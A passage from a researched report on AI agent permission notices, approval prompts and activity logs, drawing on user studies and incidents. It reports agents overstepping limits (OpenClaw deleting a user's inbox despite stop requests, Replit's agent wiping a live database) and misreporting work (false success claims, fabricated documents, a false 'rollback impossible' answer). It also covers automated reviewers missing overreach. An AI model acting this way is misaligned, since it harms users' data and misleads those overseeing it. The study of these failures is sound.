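To see how often this might happen, Yan simulated a rule that forbade one category of action at a time. Using the model's labels, the rule let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. At the 14% error rate, if only one of an agent's tools could delete files, a notice based on the labels would have about a one in seven chance of not mentioning deletion.

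A notice about the whole agent is less affected by mistakes about individual tools than a rule applied to each tool. If five tools can delete files and that ability is missed in one of them, the notice will still list deletion because of the other four. The notice is least reliable about unusual abilities, such as when only one tool in thirty can publish to a public website, and users are least likely to guess those abilities.

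The error rate may be lower for ordinary tools, since Yan's set was deliberately difficult. But the model was also inconsistent. When Yan ran it ten times on each of ten difficult tools, it gave five of them different action labels on different runs, so two people who connected the same tool could see different notices. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced the share that passed without review only from 14% to 11%, and raised unnecessary prompts from 4% to 7%.

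A notice could match the human labels perfectly and still be false, because the people who wrote those labels also saw only the tools' descriptions. Anyone labelling the PDF converter that Shi and colleagues found would reasonably conclude that it kept the file on the user's computer. If an agent has a fixed set of tools, its developer can avoid much of this problem by having someone check each label against the code, and again when the tool changes. Automatic labels are more useful when users add their own tools, and developers should then state in the notice that nobody has verified the labels.

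People can make poor decisions even when labels are accurate. In Yan's experiment with 113 people, those who set rules by category blocked fewer unrequested actions than those who reviewed each action individually.

### What users of five commercial agents could not see or set

A notice also has to match the controls the user has. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users influence an agent's permissions, then tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026.

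Six of the proposals let users write rules in ordinary language instead of a technical format. In some of these, a model translates the rule into a form the software can enforce, and the user may never see the translation. Another five predict suitable permissions from the user's request or the state of the task, so the user may have no rule to read beforehand.

Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities: little effort for users, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that gives the same result every time. None of the 21 proposals fully achieved all three, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. The commercial agents were better at letting users do this, but each had gaps.

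| Agent | What users could set | What they could not see or set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (chat) | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", an automated reviewer sometimes approved actions without telling them |
| Claude Cowork | Access to folders on their computer | They could not revoke that access within the app, and old sessions kept it |
| ChatGPT (chat mode) | A decision on each action that needed permission | They could not approve actions in advance |
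| ChatGPT (agent mode) | No permission rules for its remote browser | They could not require approval before it opened Gmail there |
| Codex | Automated review on or off | They could not choose it for some tools and not others |

The setting in Claude's chat app is the most troubling for disclosure because its on-screen label was wrong. With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's console showed that the software had marked the action as not requiring approval. Claude said it had inferred permission from the request. That may well have been a sensible reading, and a draft does little harm, but a user who chose "Needs approval" would expect to be asked. The settings may have changed since the test, now that Anthropic has announced automated review as the default in most Claude apps.

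ChatGPT's permission rules differed between chat mode and agent mode, so someone who learned the rules in one would have been wrong about the other. In chat mode, ChatGPT asked before every action that needed permission, including actions in Gmail. In agent mode, it could reach the same mailbox through a remote browser, where those permissions did not apply. OpenAI had built in approval for some sensitive steps, such as paying at a checkout, but users could not add approval requirements of their own.

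Michael and Roesner could not examine the internal workings of these five products, and they warn that agents change quickly and may behave differently from one attempt to the next. Their findings are best read as examples of how a permission screen can mislead users, not as a current ranking of the products.

### What developers publish

People who want to compare agents before choosing one depend on what developers publish. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded 45 kinds of information about each of 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025, in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They used public documents, websites and demonstrations. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30.

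They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields, including 135 of the 240 on safety. Only ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a *system card*, a developer's report on testing and risks, that covered the agent itself and not just the model inside it. A report on the model alone gives little information about an agent's tools, memory and permissions, which determine much of what can go wrong for its user.

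Other gaps concern what a user would want to know on the first day. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four autonomous agents did not. For 21 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI, although this was before the EU began requiring it in August 2026. According to the AI Agent Index website, developers disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy.

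An empty field means the researchers found no public information, so the developer may still have done the testing or built the control. The index also measures what companies publish, not what they show on screen, so an agent could have an excellent system card that none of its users open, or a clear first screen and no system card.

### A one-screen disclosure for a mail and calendar agent

Suppose a developer builds an agent that handles the traveller's Gmail and calendar. To write the notice, the developer can start from the inventory that Nannini and colleagues recommend, then cut it down to what she needs before deciding whether to connect. The result might look like this:

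> **Before you connect your mail and calendar**
>
> The agent **reads** all your email, including old messages and attachments, and everything in your calendar. It may open private messages that your request does not need. It writes drafts, files email in folders and adds events that only you can see **without asking**. It **asks before** sending an email, inviting people, changing a shared meeting or putting email in the bin, which deletes it after 30 days. It **cannot** make payments or empty the bin itself. It **shares** what it reads with us and with the company that runs its language model. It **remembers** what you tell it and what it guesses about you, and you can check or delete this under Memory. You can press **Stop** to stop it or **Disconnect** to end its access, but neither brings back an email it has sent.

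This is about 130 words long. Apart from the information about personal data, it goes beyond what EU law now requires for an ordinary agent. It covers all four of Yan's consequences without naming a scope or a tool. Reading comes first because the agent can do it as soon as the account is connected, and the user sees nothing when it does.

The developer can print "Asks first" only if the software blocks each of these actions until the user approves. Telling the model to ask is not enough. Yan recounts how a safety researcher instructed an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. "Cannot empty the bin" is easier to guarantee, because an agent without Google's broadest Gmail scope cannot delete mail immediately and permanently, whatever the model outputs. Google advises developers to request that scope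 only if their app needs to delete mail this way.

The screen cannot show which messages the agent will open or what it will do with them, because that depends on requests the traveller has not yet made. *ADEPTS*, a design framework from Meta (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), calls for agents to show users their inputs, reasoning, plans and past actions in enough detail for oversight. Of these, the screen can show only the possible inputs before the agent starts.

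The names of scopes and tools belong on a linked page, along with storage periods and the full privacy notice. The developer should show the screen again whenever a new tool lets the agent do something with a new kind of consequence, such as spending money. If the screen appeared after every minor update, people would probably learn to close it without reading it.

Leaving out the risk of hidden instructions is harder to justify. This agent reads private mail, receives messages from strangers and can send email, which together make up the lethal trifecta. But a general warning on the first day would give the traveller nothing to do, because she can hardly stop strangers from writing to her. She can act on a warning later, when the agent asks to send a message and she can see the recipient and the text. The developer should also limit the damage in the software, for example by preventing the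 agent from loading outside web pages while it has her mail open.

The notice also omits how often the agent makes mistakes. The developer may have a figure from its own tests, but a single percentage would combine harmless errors with serious ones and might not apply to her mailbox.

Nobody has tested this wording on users. A developer could easily do so by showing it to people for a minute, hiding it, and asking whether the agent can read a five-year-old letter from their doctor, whether it can cancel a meeting without asking, and whether pressing Disconnect will recall an email. If many of them get the first question wrong, the line about reading needs rewriting, even if it is accurate.

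## Asking users for permission while the agent works

The notice tells the traveller that her mail agent will ask before it sends an email or invites people to a meeting. These requests arrive while the agent is working, often when she is doing something else. Most of the evidence on how people answer them comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents heavily. Yan's experiment, with people who work outside software, is the main exception.

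### From tool call to answer

For each action, the agent's model outputs a tool call, which names a tool and its inputs, such as the recipient and text of an email. The harness holds the call while determining how to handle it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this step in detail for auto mode, in which a second model's check replaces most permission requests to the user.

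The harness first applies fixed rules. It lets through tools that only read or search files, along with anything the user has allowed in advance. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because programmers can review those changes later. All other calls, including web requests and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), go to the reviewing model.

The reviewing model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks a call, it checks the call again with more careful reasoning. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, but the two steps together blocked only 0.4%. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from it, since they might persuade it to approve something dangerous. Anthropic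 also hides the web pages and files the agent has read, since they might contain an attacker's instructions.

When a tool call needs the user's approval, the harness shows a description of the call with buttons to allow or deny it. The user's answer may apply once or become a rule for later calls. If the user denies the call, the harness sends the refusal to the model, and the agent usually tries another way to finish the task.

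Stored answers to permission requests can let an agent do much more than the user intended. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands. It found that 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules that allowed nearly as much, such as one allowing any Python program.

Refusals can be unclear too. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed a programmer who turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the programmer could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. The paper recommends giving users separate options for refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, an agent told only not to open a password file could still look for the password elsewhere,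 so the user might want to forbid anything that requires the password.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, was trying out OpenClaw when the agent began deleting her email. Willison (2026) reproduces her account. She had asked the agent to look through the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox.

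Her real inbox was much larger. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, and every email it reads takes up some of that space. Tom's Hardware explains that when the window fills up, the software compresses the earlier text and loses some of it. Yue had given her instruction earlier in the chat, and the compression removed it.

At 6:00 p.m., she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes, she told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capital letters. It kept issuing commands to bin everything old. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

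Yue's original instruction and her messages telling the agent to stop were both text that the model might not follow. An *enforced limit* works outside the model, in the harness or the mail service. If the harness had held every deletion until Yue pressed a button, the agent could still have lost her instruction and proposed the same deletions, but it couldn't have deleted the emails without her approval. A stop button should likewise end the program instead of sending it another message.

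According to Tom's Hardware, the agent apologised and said it would make her request a permanent rule. A rule saved in the agent's own notes might survive the next compression, but it is still an instruction that the model may not follow. Only twelve of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed enforce permissions without relying on a model's judgement.

Users often can't tell which kind of protection they have. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) cites complaints from users of programming agents, including one that a supposedly read-only "plan mode" ran destructive commands and another that such a mode relied entirely on instructions to the model.

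An enforced limit also has to cover every way the agent could get the same result. Yue's agent deleted mail by running shell commands, so blocking a tool called "delete_email" would not have helped. Giving it read-only access to her mailbox would have been much safer, and would have been enough because she had asked only for suggestions.

### Four ways to divide the decisions

Requests to the user are one part of a permission system, and designers can combine them with other checks in several ways.

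| Design | What the user decides | What runs without a request |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Each tool call | Nothing |
| Automated review | Calls that the reviewing model passes on | Calls that the model judges safe and in line with the task |
| Standing rules | "Allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, then each call under "ask" | Calls under "allow" |
| Approval of a plan | The proposed steps, before work starts | Steps in the plan, unless another check applies |

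Approving every action gives users the most control in principle, but also interrupts them most often. Automated review avoids most of these interruptions, but users may not know what the model allowed or why. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents tend to offer only these two extremes. Standing rules are more predictable, but users have to write them before knowing which cases they will cover.

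Approving a plan lets people judge the purpose of the work instead of isolated commands. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests. They probably read plans more closely, but the comparison exaggerates the difference, because someone may reject a plan just to try another approach, while there is rarely a reason to refuse a command that lists the files in a folder. A plan leaves out details the agent hasn't discovered yet, so a traveller might approve "book a hotel near the conference centre" and then object to the hotel.

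### How often people approve, and how experience changes this

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and in August it reported the 97% quoted at the start of this reference. It did not explain the difference, so these figures don't necessarily show that users became less careful.

Experienced users skip permission requests more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

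Anthropic interprets this as users moving from checking each step in advance to watching and stepping in when necessary. That may be true of some users, but the evidence is thin. Experienced users still let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting, and The Decoder concludes that they don't intervene much more often than beginners. Users also interrupt for reasons other than mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, they did so most often to provide missing technical information or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

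Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous request among harmless ones. It hired 1,053 testers and told them they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything harmful.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They caught just 6 of the 116 commands the automated reviewer missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%.

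The testers weren't working on their own projects and risked nothing, so owners of real code might do better. Anthropic also sells the product it tested. Still, 13.6% is so low that people could do much better and still approve most dangerous commands.

The automated reviewer is less impressive on real cases. It missed 17% of 52 actions in which Anthropic's agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. When the reviewer missed an action, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says the mode is no substitute for careful human review of important systems. Willison agrees that it is better than constant permission requests, but points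 out that it still let through 11% of the commands in the large test.

### How programmers decide

Between June and August 2026, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 people who write software about how they handle agents' permission requests. They then surveyed 115 others to see whether the same habits were common. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Nearly half of respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully. A third said they skim them, and about a fifth approve by default. Many look at only one detail, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command (25.2%). One interviewee said that reading everything was exhausting, and another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent.

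About three quarters of the respondents (76.6%) look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly all (98.1%) are more willing to approve an action if it is read-only, and most are more willing if it runs in an isolated environment (82.2%) or has a clearly limited scope (81.3%). Two thirds are less willing if the request doesn't fit the task.

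These rules of thumb are sensible but would not transfer well to the traveller's agent. Reading a folder of program code is fairly safe, but reading her mailbox can expose her medical letters. The practitioners seem to know this, since 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to their email or other personal information, but the traveller's agent cannot work without that access.

Familiarity and pressure make people less careful. A third of participants said they had paid less attention to requests over time. One interviewee said that with a deadline three hours away, they would read nothing and only test whether the program worked. Some systems learn from users' past answers, but Salerno and colleagues warn developers against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because users may have approved requests out of inattention or haste.

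These are people's own descriptions of their behaviour, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that they read carefully less often than they think. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a November survey in which 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Most of the developers were very worried about leaks and unsafe commands, but those who were worried were no more careful than the rest. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were more likely than others to approve six of the seven types of action without close review.

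### Yan's comparison of three designs

Yan tested permission designs in August 2026 on 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions. The assistant sorted their inbox and calendar in the morning, got them to the airport in the afternoon and finished their travel plans in the evening.

Eleven actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond what the task called for. Participants saw the same plain description of each action, including any amount, recipient or data involved, but Yan did not tell them which were overreach.

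The three groups differed in how they gave permission:

- 34 people approved or refused every action.
- 44 people had an automated reviewer, which let eight necessary actions run and passed the other ten to them, including all seven cases of overreach.
- 35 people first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of Yan's four consequences (spending, sending, deleting and accessing private information). Five harmless actions fitted none of these and ran automatically.

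People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, those with the automated reviewer blocked 53.9%, and those with standing rules blocked 39.6%. After adjusting for differences between the actions and their order, Yan estimated that people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than those with the automated reviewer. The second difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead in every group.

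The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to an average of 10.9. They did not reliably save time, because setting them also took time. The total was 129 seconds with rules and 142 without. The saving might be larger over weeks of use.

The table shows the share of people who approved each case of overreach when the assistant asked. For the group with rules, it includes only those whose rule was "ask".

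| Overreaching action | Every action approved | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
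| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

### Why people's own rules protected them less

The 35 people with rules set 140 in total, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Because an "ask" rule leaves each decision to the participant, the rules sent 199 of the group's 245 overreaching actions (seven per person) to participants for approval. They blocked another 31 and allowed 15. Participants approved 133 of the 199 requests, so 148 overreaching actions went ahead in total.

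Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. A rule never to spend money would have blocked the airport ride that the user had requested, and the "never" rules in the experiment did block 11 necessary actions. But this does not fully explain the choice, because 23 of the 35 people also chose "ask" for reading private data, which was never necessary during the simulated day. They had to set the rule without knowing what would happen that day, so they may have wanted to decide later.

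The "ask" rules explain why the design did not help, but not why it did worse, because people in the first group also had to answer a request for every action. The whole shortfall came from how people with rules answered when the assistant asked. If they had refused overreach when asked as often as the first group did, they would have blocked about 61% of it, slightly more than that group.

Approval fatigue doesn't convincingly explain those answers. The people with rules saw fewer requests than those who had to approve every action, and about as many as those with the automated reviewer, who approved fewer of them. The table leaves out people who chose "never", but that can't fully explain the difference either. The overall result includes their blocked actions, and 60% of overreach still went ahead, compared with 40% in the first group.

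People who had just written rules may have felt already protected. Or they may have seen that kind of action as acceptable in principle because they had chosen "ask" over "never". Both are guesses, because Yan did not ask participants for their reasons and says the study cannot identify the cause. Some participants did change their minds. Before the simulated day, they had said whether an assistant should do various things automatically, ask first or never do them. In 56 cases, a person had said "never" to an overreaching action but then set an "ask" rule that covered it. The person approved the action in 24 of those cases.

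Excluding the call to the airport, people with rules approved 61% of the requests for overreach, while people who were asked to approve every action approved 32%. Nearly everyone wanted the call, and it is hard to say that they were wrong. Arguably, an approved action is not really overreach, since the user has agreed to it. Few people would regret a $12 insurance policy, but a deleted timesheet or a public post that the house is empty is more serious.

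Nobody's money or messages were at risk in the experiment, which lasted about 11 minutes. Real users might be more careful at first and less careful after a month. Yan also added people to the group with rules after the initial random assignment. The gap was 25 points in the original sample, where only 16 people had rules. The finding is good evidence against assuming that writing their own rules protects people, but it does not show that standing rules are a bad idea, since very few participants used them to decide anything.

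Participants reported feeling in control in all three designs, so developers cannot rely on satisfaction surveys to tell whether a permission system works. Yan suggests that the settings screen show examples of the requests an "ask" rule would produce. The software could also suggest narrower rules based on past answers, such as allowing messages to one colleague but asking about new recipients. The user would have to confirm each suggestion, which partly addresses Salerno and colleagues' worry that the software would learn from clicks people make when tired.

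### Asking only where a mistake would be permanent

The most obvious remedy is to ask less often, and only about actions that users cannot undo. Anthropic used a model to classify nearly a million tool calls by agents built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would interrupt the user about once every 125 calls.

A personal assistant would have to ask much more often, because nine of the 18 actions in Yan's simulated day spent money, contacted or informed other people, or permanently deleted something. Whether an action can be undone is also a poor guide to its effect on privacy. Reading a user's bank statement changes nothing in her account, but she can't take back what the agent has read.

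For other actions, the software can make mistakes easier to undo. Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action, followed by a chance to undo it. For programming agents, *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace and holds back a command's effects until someone approves them. This lets the person judge what the command would do, which may not be clear from its text. If the person rejects the effects, the software restores the snapshot, which can recover a folder but can't recall an email sent to the wrong person.

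Asking less often will probably not be enough, because Anthropic's testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The remaining requests also need to be easier to judge.

### Explaining the action in plain language

The shell command "rm -rf" followed by a folder name deletes that folder and everything in it, usually permanently. Many users can't understand shell commands, and some who can don't read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* cites one user who repeatedly approved this kind of deletion without reading the requests. Other complaints were that a notification left out the command and that a window scrolled past the agent's reasons before the user could read them.

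Tencent's programming agent CodeBuddy explains commands in plain language for this reason. Claude Code offers a similar explanation of a command and its risks if the user presses a key, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The handbook also advises users to ask which files, accounts or computers a command affects, whether it names an exact target or uses a broad pattern, whether they can reverse it, whether it could reveal a password, and whether the agent could get the same information first by only reading. These are good questions, but a user who has to press a key and work through all five for every request will soon stop, so it would be better for the request to include the answers.

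Plain wording has limits too. Everyone in Yan's experiment saw clear descriptions, such as "Read your recent bank transactions". More than a third of the people who were asked to approve each action still approved that one. They probably understood what the assistant would do but did not check whether the task required it.

A request could help users by comparing the action with the task. Salerno and colleagues recommend this, distinguishing what an agent may do from what the user intended. The traveller might see: "Read your bank transactions? You asked for a trip itinerary, which does not need them." But software has to make this comparison, and Anthropic's reviewer made most of its mistakes in deciding what the user had agreed to. Wrongly reassuring users could be worse than not reassuring them at all. Whether an action is reversible is easier to state reliably, and Salerno and colleagues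 suggest showing this in the request, along with how to recover.

### Confirming in the middle of a task

If an agent asks for confirmation only at the end, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Suppose the traveller's agent reads the wrong conference date in an old email. It then chooses flights, a hotel and a restaurant for the wrong week, and she has to reject the whole trip. If the agent asked her about the date before it started searching, she could answer in a few seconds.

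Salerno and colleagues cite work by Zhou and colleagues, who treated the placement of such checks as a scheduling problem. Their 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end. This result shows only what people like, and Yan's participants also liked designs that protected them poorly. But the argument about early mistakes does not depend on preferences. It implies that designers should place a check after a decision on which many later steps depend, and before the agent takes those steps.

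An agent can also stop to ask when it is unsure. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), while only 11% of stops were to get approval for an action. A traveller who is asked to choose between two flights has to think about what she wants and cannot just press "allow". But the agent has to recognise that it is unsure, and Yue's agent showed no sign of doubt while it emptied her inbox.

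## Showing users afterwards what the agent did

Permission requests cover only some of an agent's actions, so users also need a record of what happened. When the traveller comes back to her mail agent, she may find a summary of its work, a list of steps, or just a new event in her calendar. These come from different sources and can contradict each other.

### Four records of the same work

| Record | What produces it | What it can show |
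|---|---|---|
| Action log | The harness, as it runs each tool call | Which tools the agent called, with what inputs, and what each one returned |
| Displayed reasoning | The model, while it works | The model's plan and its stated reasons for each step |
| Agent's summary | The model, usually at the end | The outcome, in ordinary language |
| Changed files and accounts | The programs and services the agent acted on | What is different now |

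The *action log* is usually the best evidence of what the agent did, but it contains only what passed through the harness. It also records whatever the other system reported, even if that was wrong. In one test in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to an online shop and received a success message that the researchers had forged. It ended the task without checking the order's status. A log of that run would show that the return succeeded, although it never went through.

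Protecting a log against tampering does not make it complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a digitally signed log lists three outgoing emails with attachments, while the mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside the logged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The paper concludes that this evidence cannot establish who sent it.

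*Displayed reasoning* can help a user spot a misunderstanding early, such as a wrong date in the plan. But IMDA warns that it may not explain the agent's actions faithfully. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents that declared a task complete when it was not. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before answering, did this in 79% of its failures on customer service tasks, the highest rate of the eight models. Its reasoning tended to justify the claim of success instead of checking it.

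The *agent's summary* is the easiest record to read and often the only one people read, but the model can leave things out or get them wrong.

*Changed files and accounts* show the result regardless of what the agent wrote about it. The traveller can open her calendar and see whether the event is there. But reading usually leaves no trace she would notice, so she depends on the log to see what data the agent accessed, such as which emails it opened.

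*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes signed receipts as further evidence. The service that receives an agent's request would sign a receipt describing what it did, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and store it in a log outside the agent's software. A receipt from the mail service might have explained the fourth email. This works only with services that agree to issue receipts.

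### Why a complete log does not inform most users

Agents produce long logs in which the important entries look much like the rest. For *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight developers of systems in which several agents cooperate. All eight found it mentally demanding to work out from the logs what a system had done. Some took notes and rebuilt the plan by hand, and one had to infer whether the agents had followed it, because the log didn't record that.

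Log entries can also mislead when read alone. A failed step may not matter if the agent succeeded another way ten steps later, and two attempts at the same thing may be far apart. If developers struggle to read such logs, the traveller is unlikely to find one wrongly opened letter among two hundred entries.

Sheng and colleagues built a display with three layers. The top layer shows the plan and whether each part succeeded, failed or never started. Selecting a part opens its actions, with a short account of progress. Selecting an action opens the raw log entries.

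They tested it with 12 developers, who each had 20 minutes to diagnose one faulty run with the layered display and 20 minutes for another with a plain chronological log. The developers identified an average of 3.67 failures with the layers and 2.25 with the plain log. The layers helped most with bad plans and skipped steps, which are hard to see when reading one entry at a time. The developers also agreed with each other more when they used the layers. Of the failures identified in a case, 58% were found by all three people who examined it with the layers, compared with 20% with the plain log.

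### A test with people who use agents

Unlike developers looking for a known failure, typical users first have to notice that something went wrong. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, studied this step with 20 people who used AI agents at least weekly. The participants watched replays of agent runs and judged whether the agent had completed the task. Every run contained an error, either in the agent's work or in its instructions.

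Each person reviewed some runs with only a chat window, which showed the instructions, a progress checklist and the final output. For other runs, they also had a graph of the completed work. Each box in the graph was a step, and lines showed which steps used results from other steps. People could click a box to see the step's inputs and outputs, and they could rerun steps.

Participants judged the run correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph (65%) and 7 of 23 with only the chat (30%). How much the graph helped depended on the error.

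| Error in the run | Correct with chat only | Correct with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The instructions sent two groups of news articles to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The instructions left out a separate sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent added old customer reviews again as if they were new | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

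The graph helped most when the mistake changed its shape. One participant noticed that the first and second sheets had branches but the third had none. It helped least with the CV, because the steps were in order and the mistake was in the content. A graph of the traveller's booking would show that the agent compared three flights, but not that it had the wrong conference date.

How people used the evidence also mattered. Those who compared sources, for example by checking the output against the instructions, were right in 17 of 23 sessions, compared with 1 of 10 for those who looked only at the final output. One participant who wrongly accepted the CV screening had seen three CVs in the folder and three rows in the spreadsheet, and assumed the screening had worked. People chose how to review, so part of this difference may be that careful people compare more.

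Every run was faulty, so someone who distrusted everything would have scored 100%. The study therefore can't show whether the graph also makes people reject good work. A language model drew the graphs from the logs. The software limited it to operations that matched the log, but the connections between steps still came from the model, so an overview like this can contain its own errors.

### Completeness against readability

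People who build agents disagree about how much to show. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of a large technology organisation who had built multi-agent systems and used them at work. One said developers want to see the inner workings, and another wanted to know at every moment what information an agent had. Others thought users gain more from a short account of what a system is for and what it achieved. Interviewees concerned with compliance wanted to trace how the system had used data.

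Naik and colleagues conclude that these needs can conflict. The detail that developers want can overwhelm users, and a version simplified for users can hide what an auditor needs. This is their interpretation of interviews in which builders described what other people need, and they did not test it.

Layers resolve much of the conflict, because the software can keep one complete log and show different amounts of it. They also fit one interviewee's observation that people usually don't care about transparency until something goes wrong. The traveller may want only one line on most days, but every log entry when a hotel says it doesn't have her booking.

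But most users will probably read only the top layer, so its contents matter most. For a personal agent, this layer should at least include failed steps, private information the agent opened, and anything the agent did that the user cannot reverse. The list of everything that went well can stay hidden until the user clicks to see it.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted data from a live database. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the deletion on X and called it "unacceptable".

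The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not recover the data. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that the agent had said a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the database, was impossible because it had destroyed all the versions. He then found that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) gives a slightly different account, in which Lemkin recovered the data manually and suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the options.

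Whether the agent invented the answer or didn't know the truth, Lemkin might have abandoned recoverable data if he had believed it. He needed a page from the database software that listed the available backups, because an agent that has just made a serious mistake is a poor source of information about whether the damage is permanent.

### How often agents misreport their work

Researchers have since found the same problem in many settings. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, define it by comparing an agent's final report with the full record of its run. Let Φ equal 1 if the evidence indicates that the agent reached the goal g, and 0 if not. An agent misreports when

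Φ(report, g) > Φ(run, g),

which can happen only if the report indicates success and the run does not. They call this deception, but their definition does not require any intention to deceive.

Researchers gave 11 models tasks that they had made impossible to complete as asked, for example by disabling the tool for reading a file. GPT-4.1 did best on that task, but still failed to disclose the problem in 27.5% of cases. Kimi K2 failed to disclose it in 97.5%. When they could not download a document, some agents wrote a fake one and saved it under the requested name. Instructions against this helped only a little. These models are now old, and the researchers designed the tasks to provoke the behaviour, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use today.

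In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared each of 435 reports that coding agents had written for programmers during real work with the log that preceded it. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence.

Few of the mistakes resembled Replit's. In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong, 69% overstated the results of work the agent had actually done. One agent sent a fix for a live service and reported that the service was "deployed and healthy", but it was still running the old version. Another tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the real program and told the user that it should start normally, but it froze on the next attempt. The set includes only errors that users noticed, so subtler kinds may be more common than it suggests.

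Misreporting may be rarer when someone else can check the result. Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer service conversations. In airline and retail tasks, agents falsely claimed success in nearly half of the cases where they failed. In phone support tasks, where the simulated customer could check whether the phone worked, the share was 3%. The tasks differed in other ways, so the customer's ability to check may not fully explain the gap. Across all conversations, including the successful ones, about 6% ended in a false claim of success.

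### Checking a summary against the log

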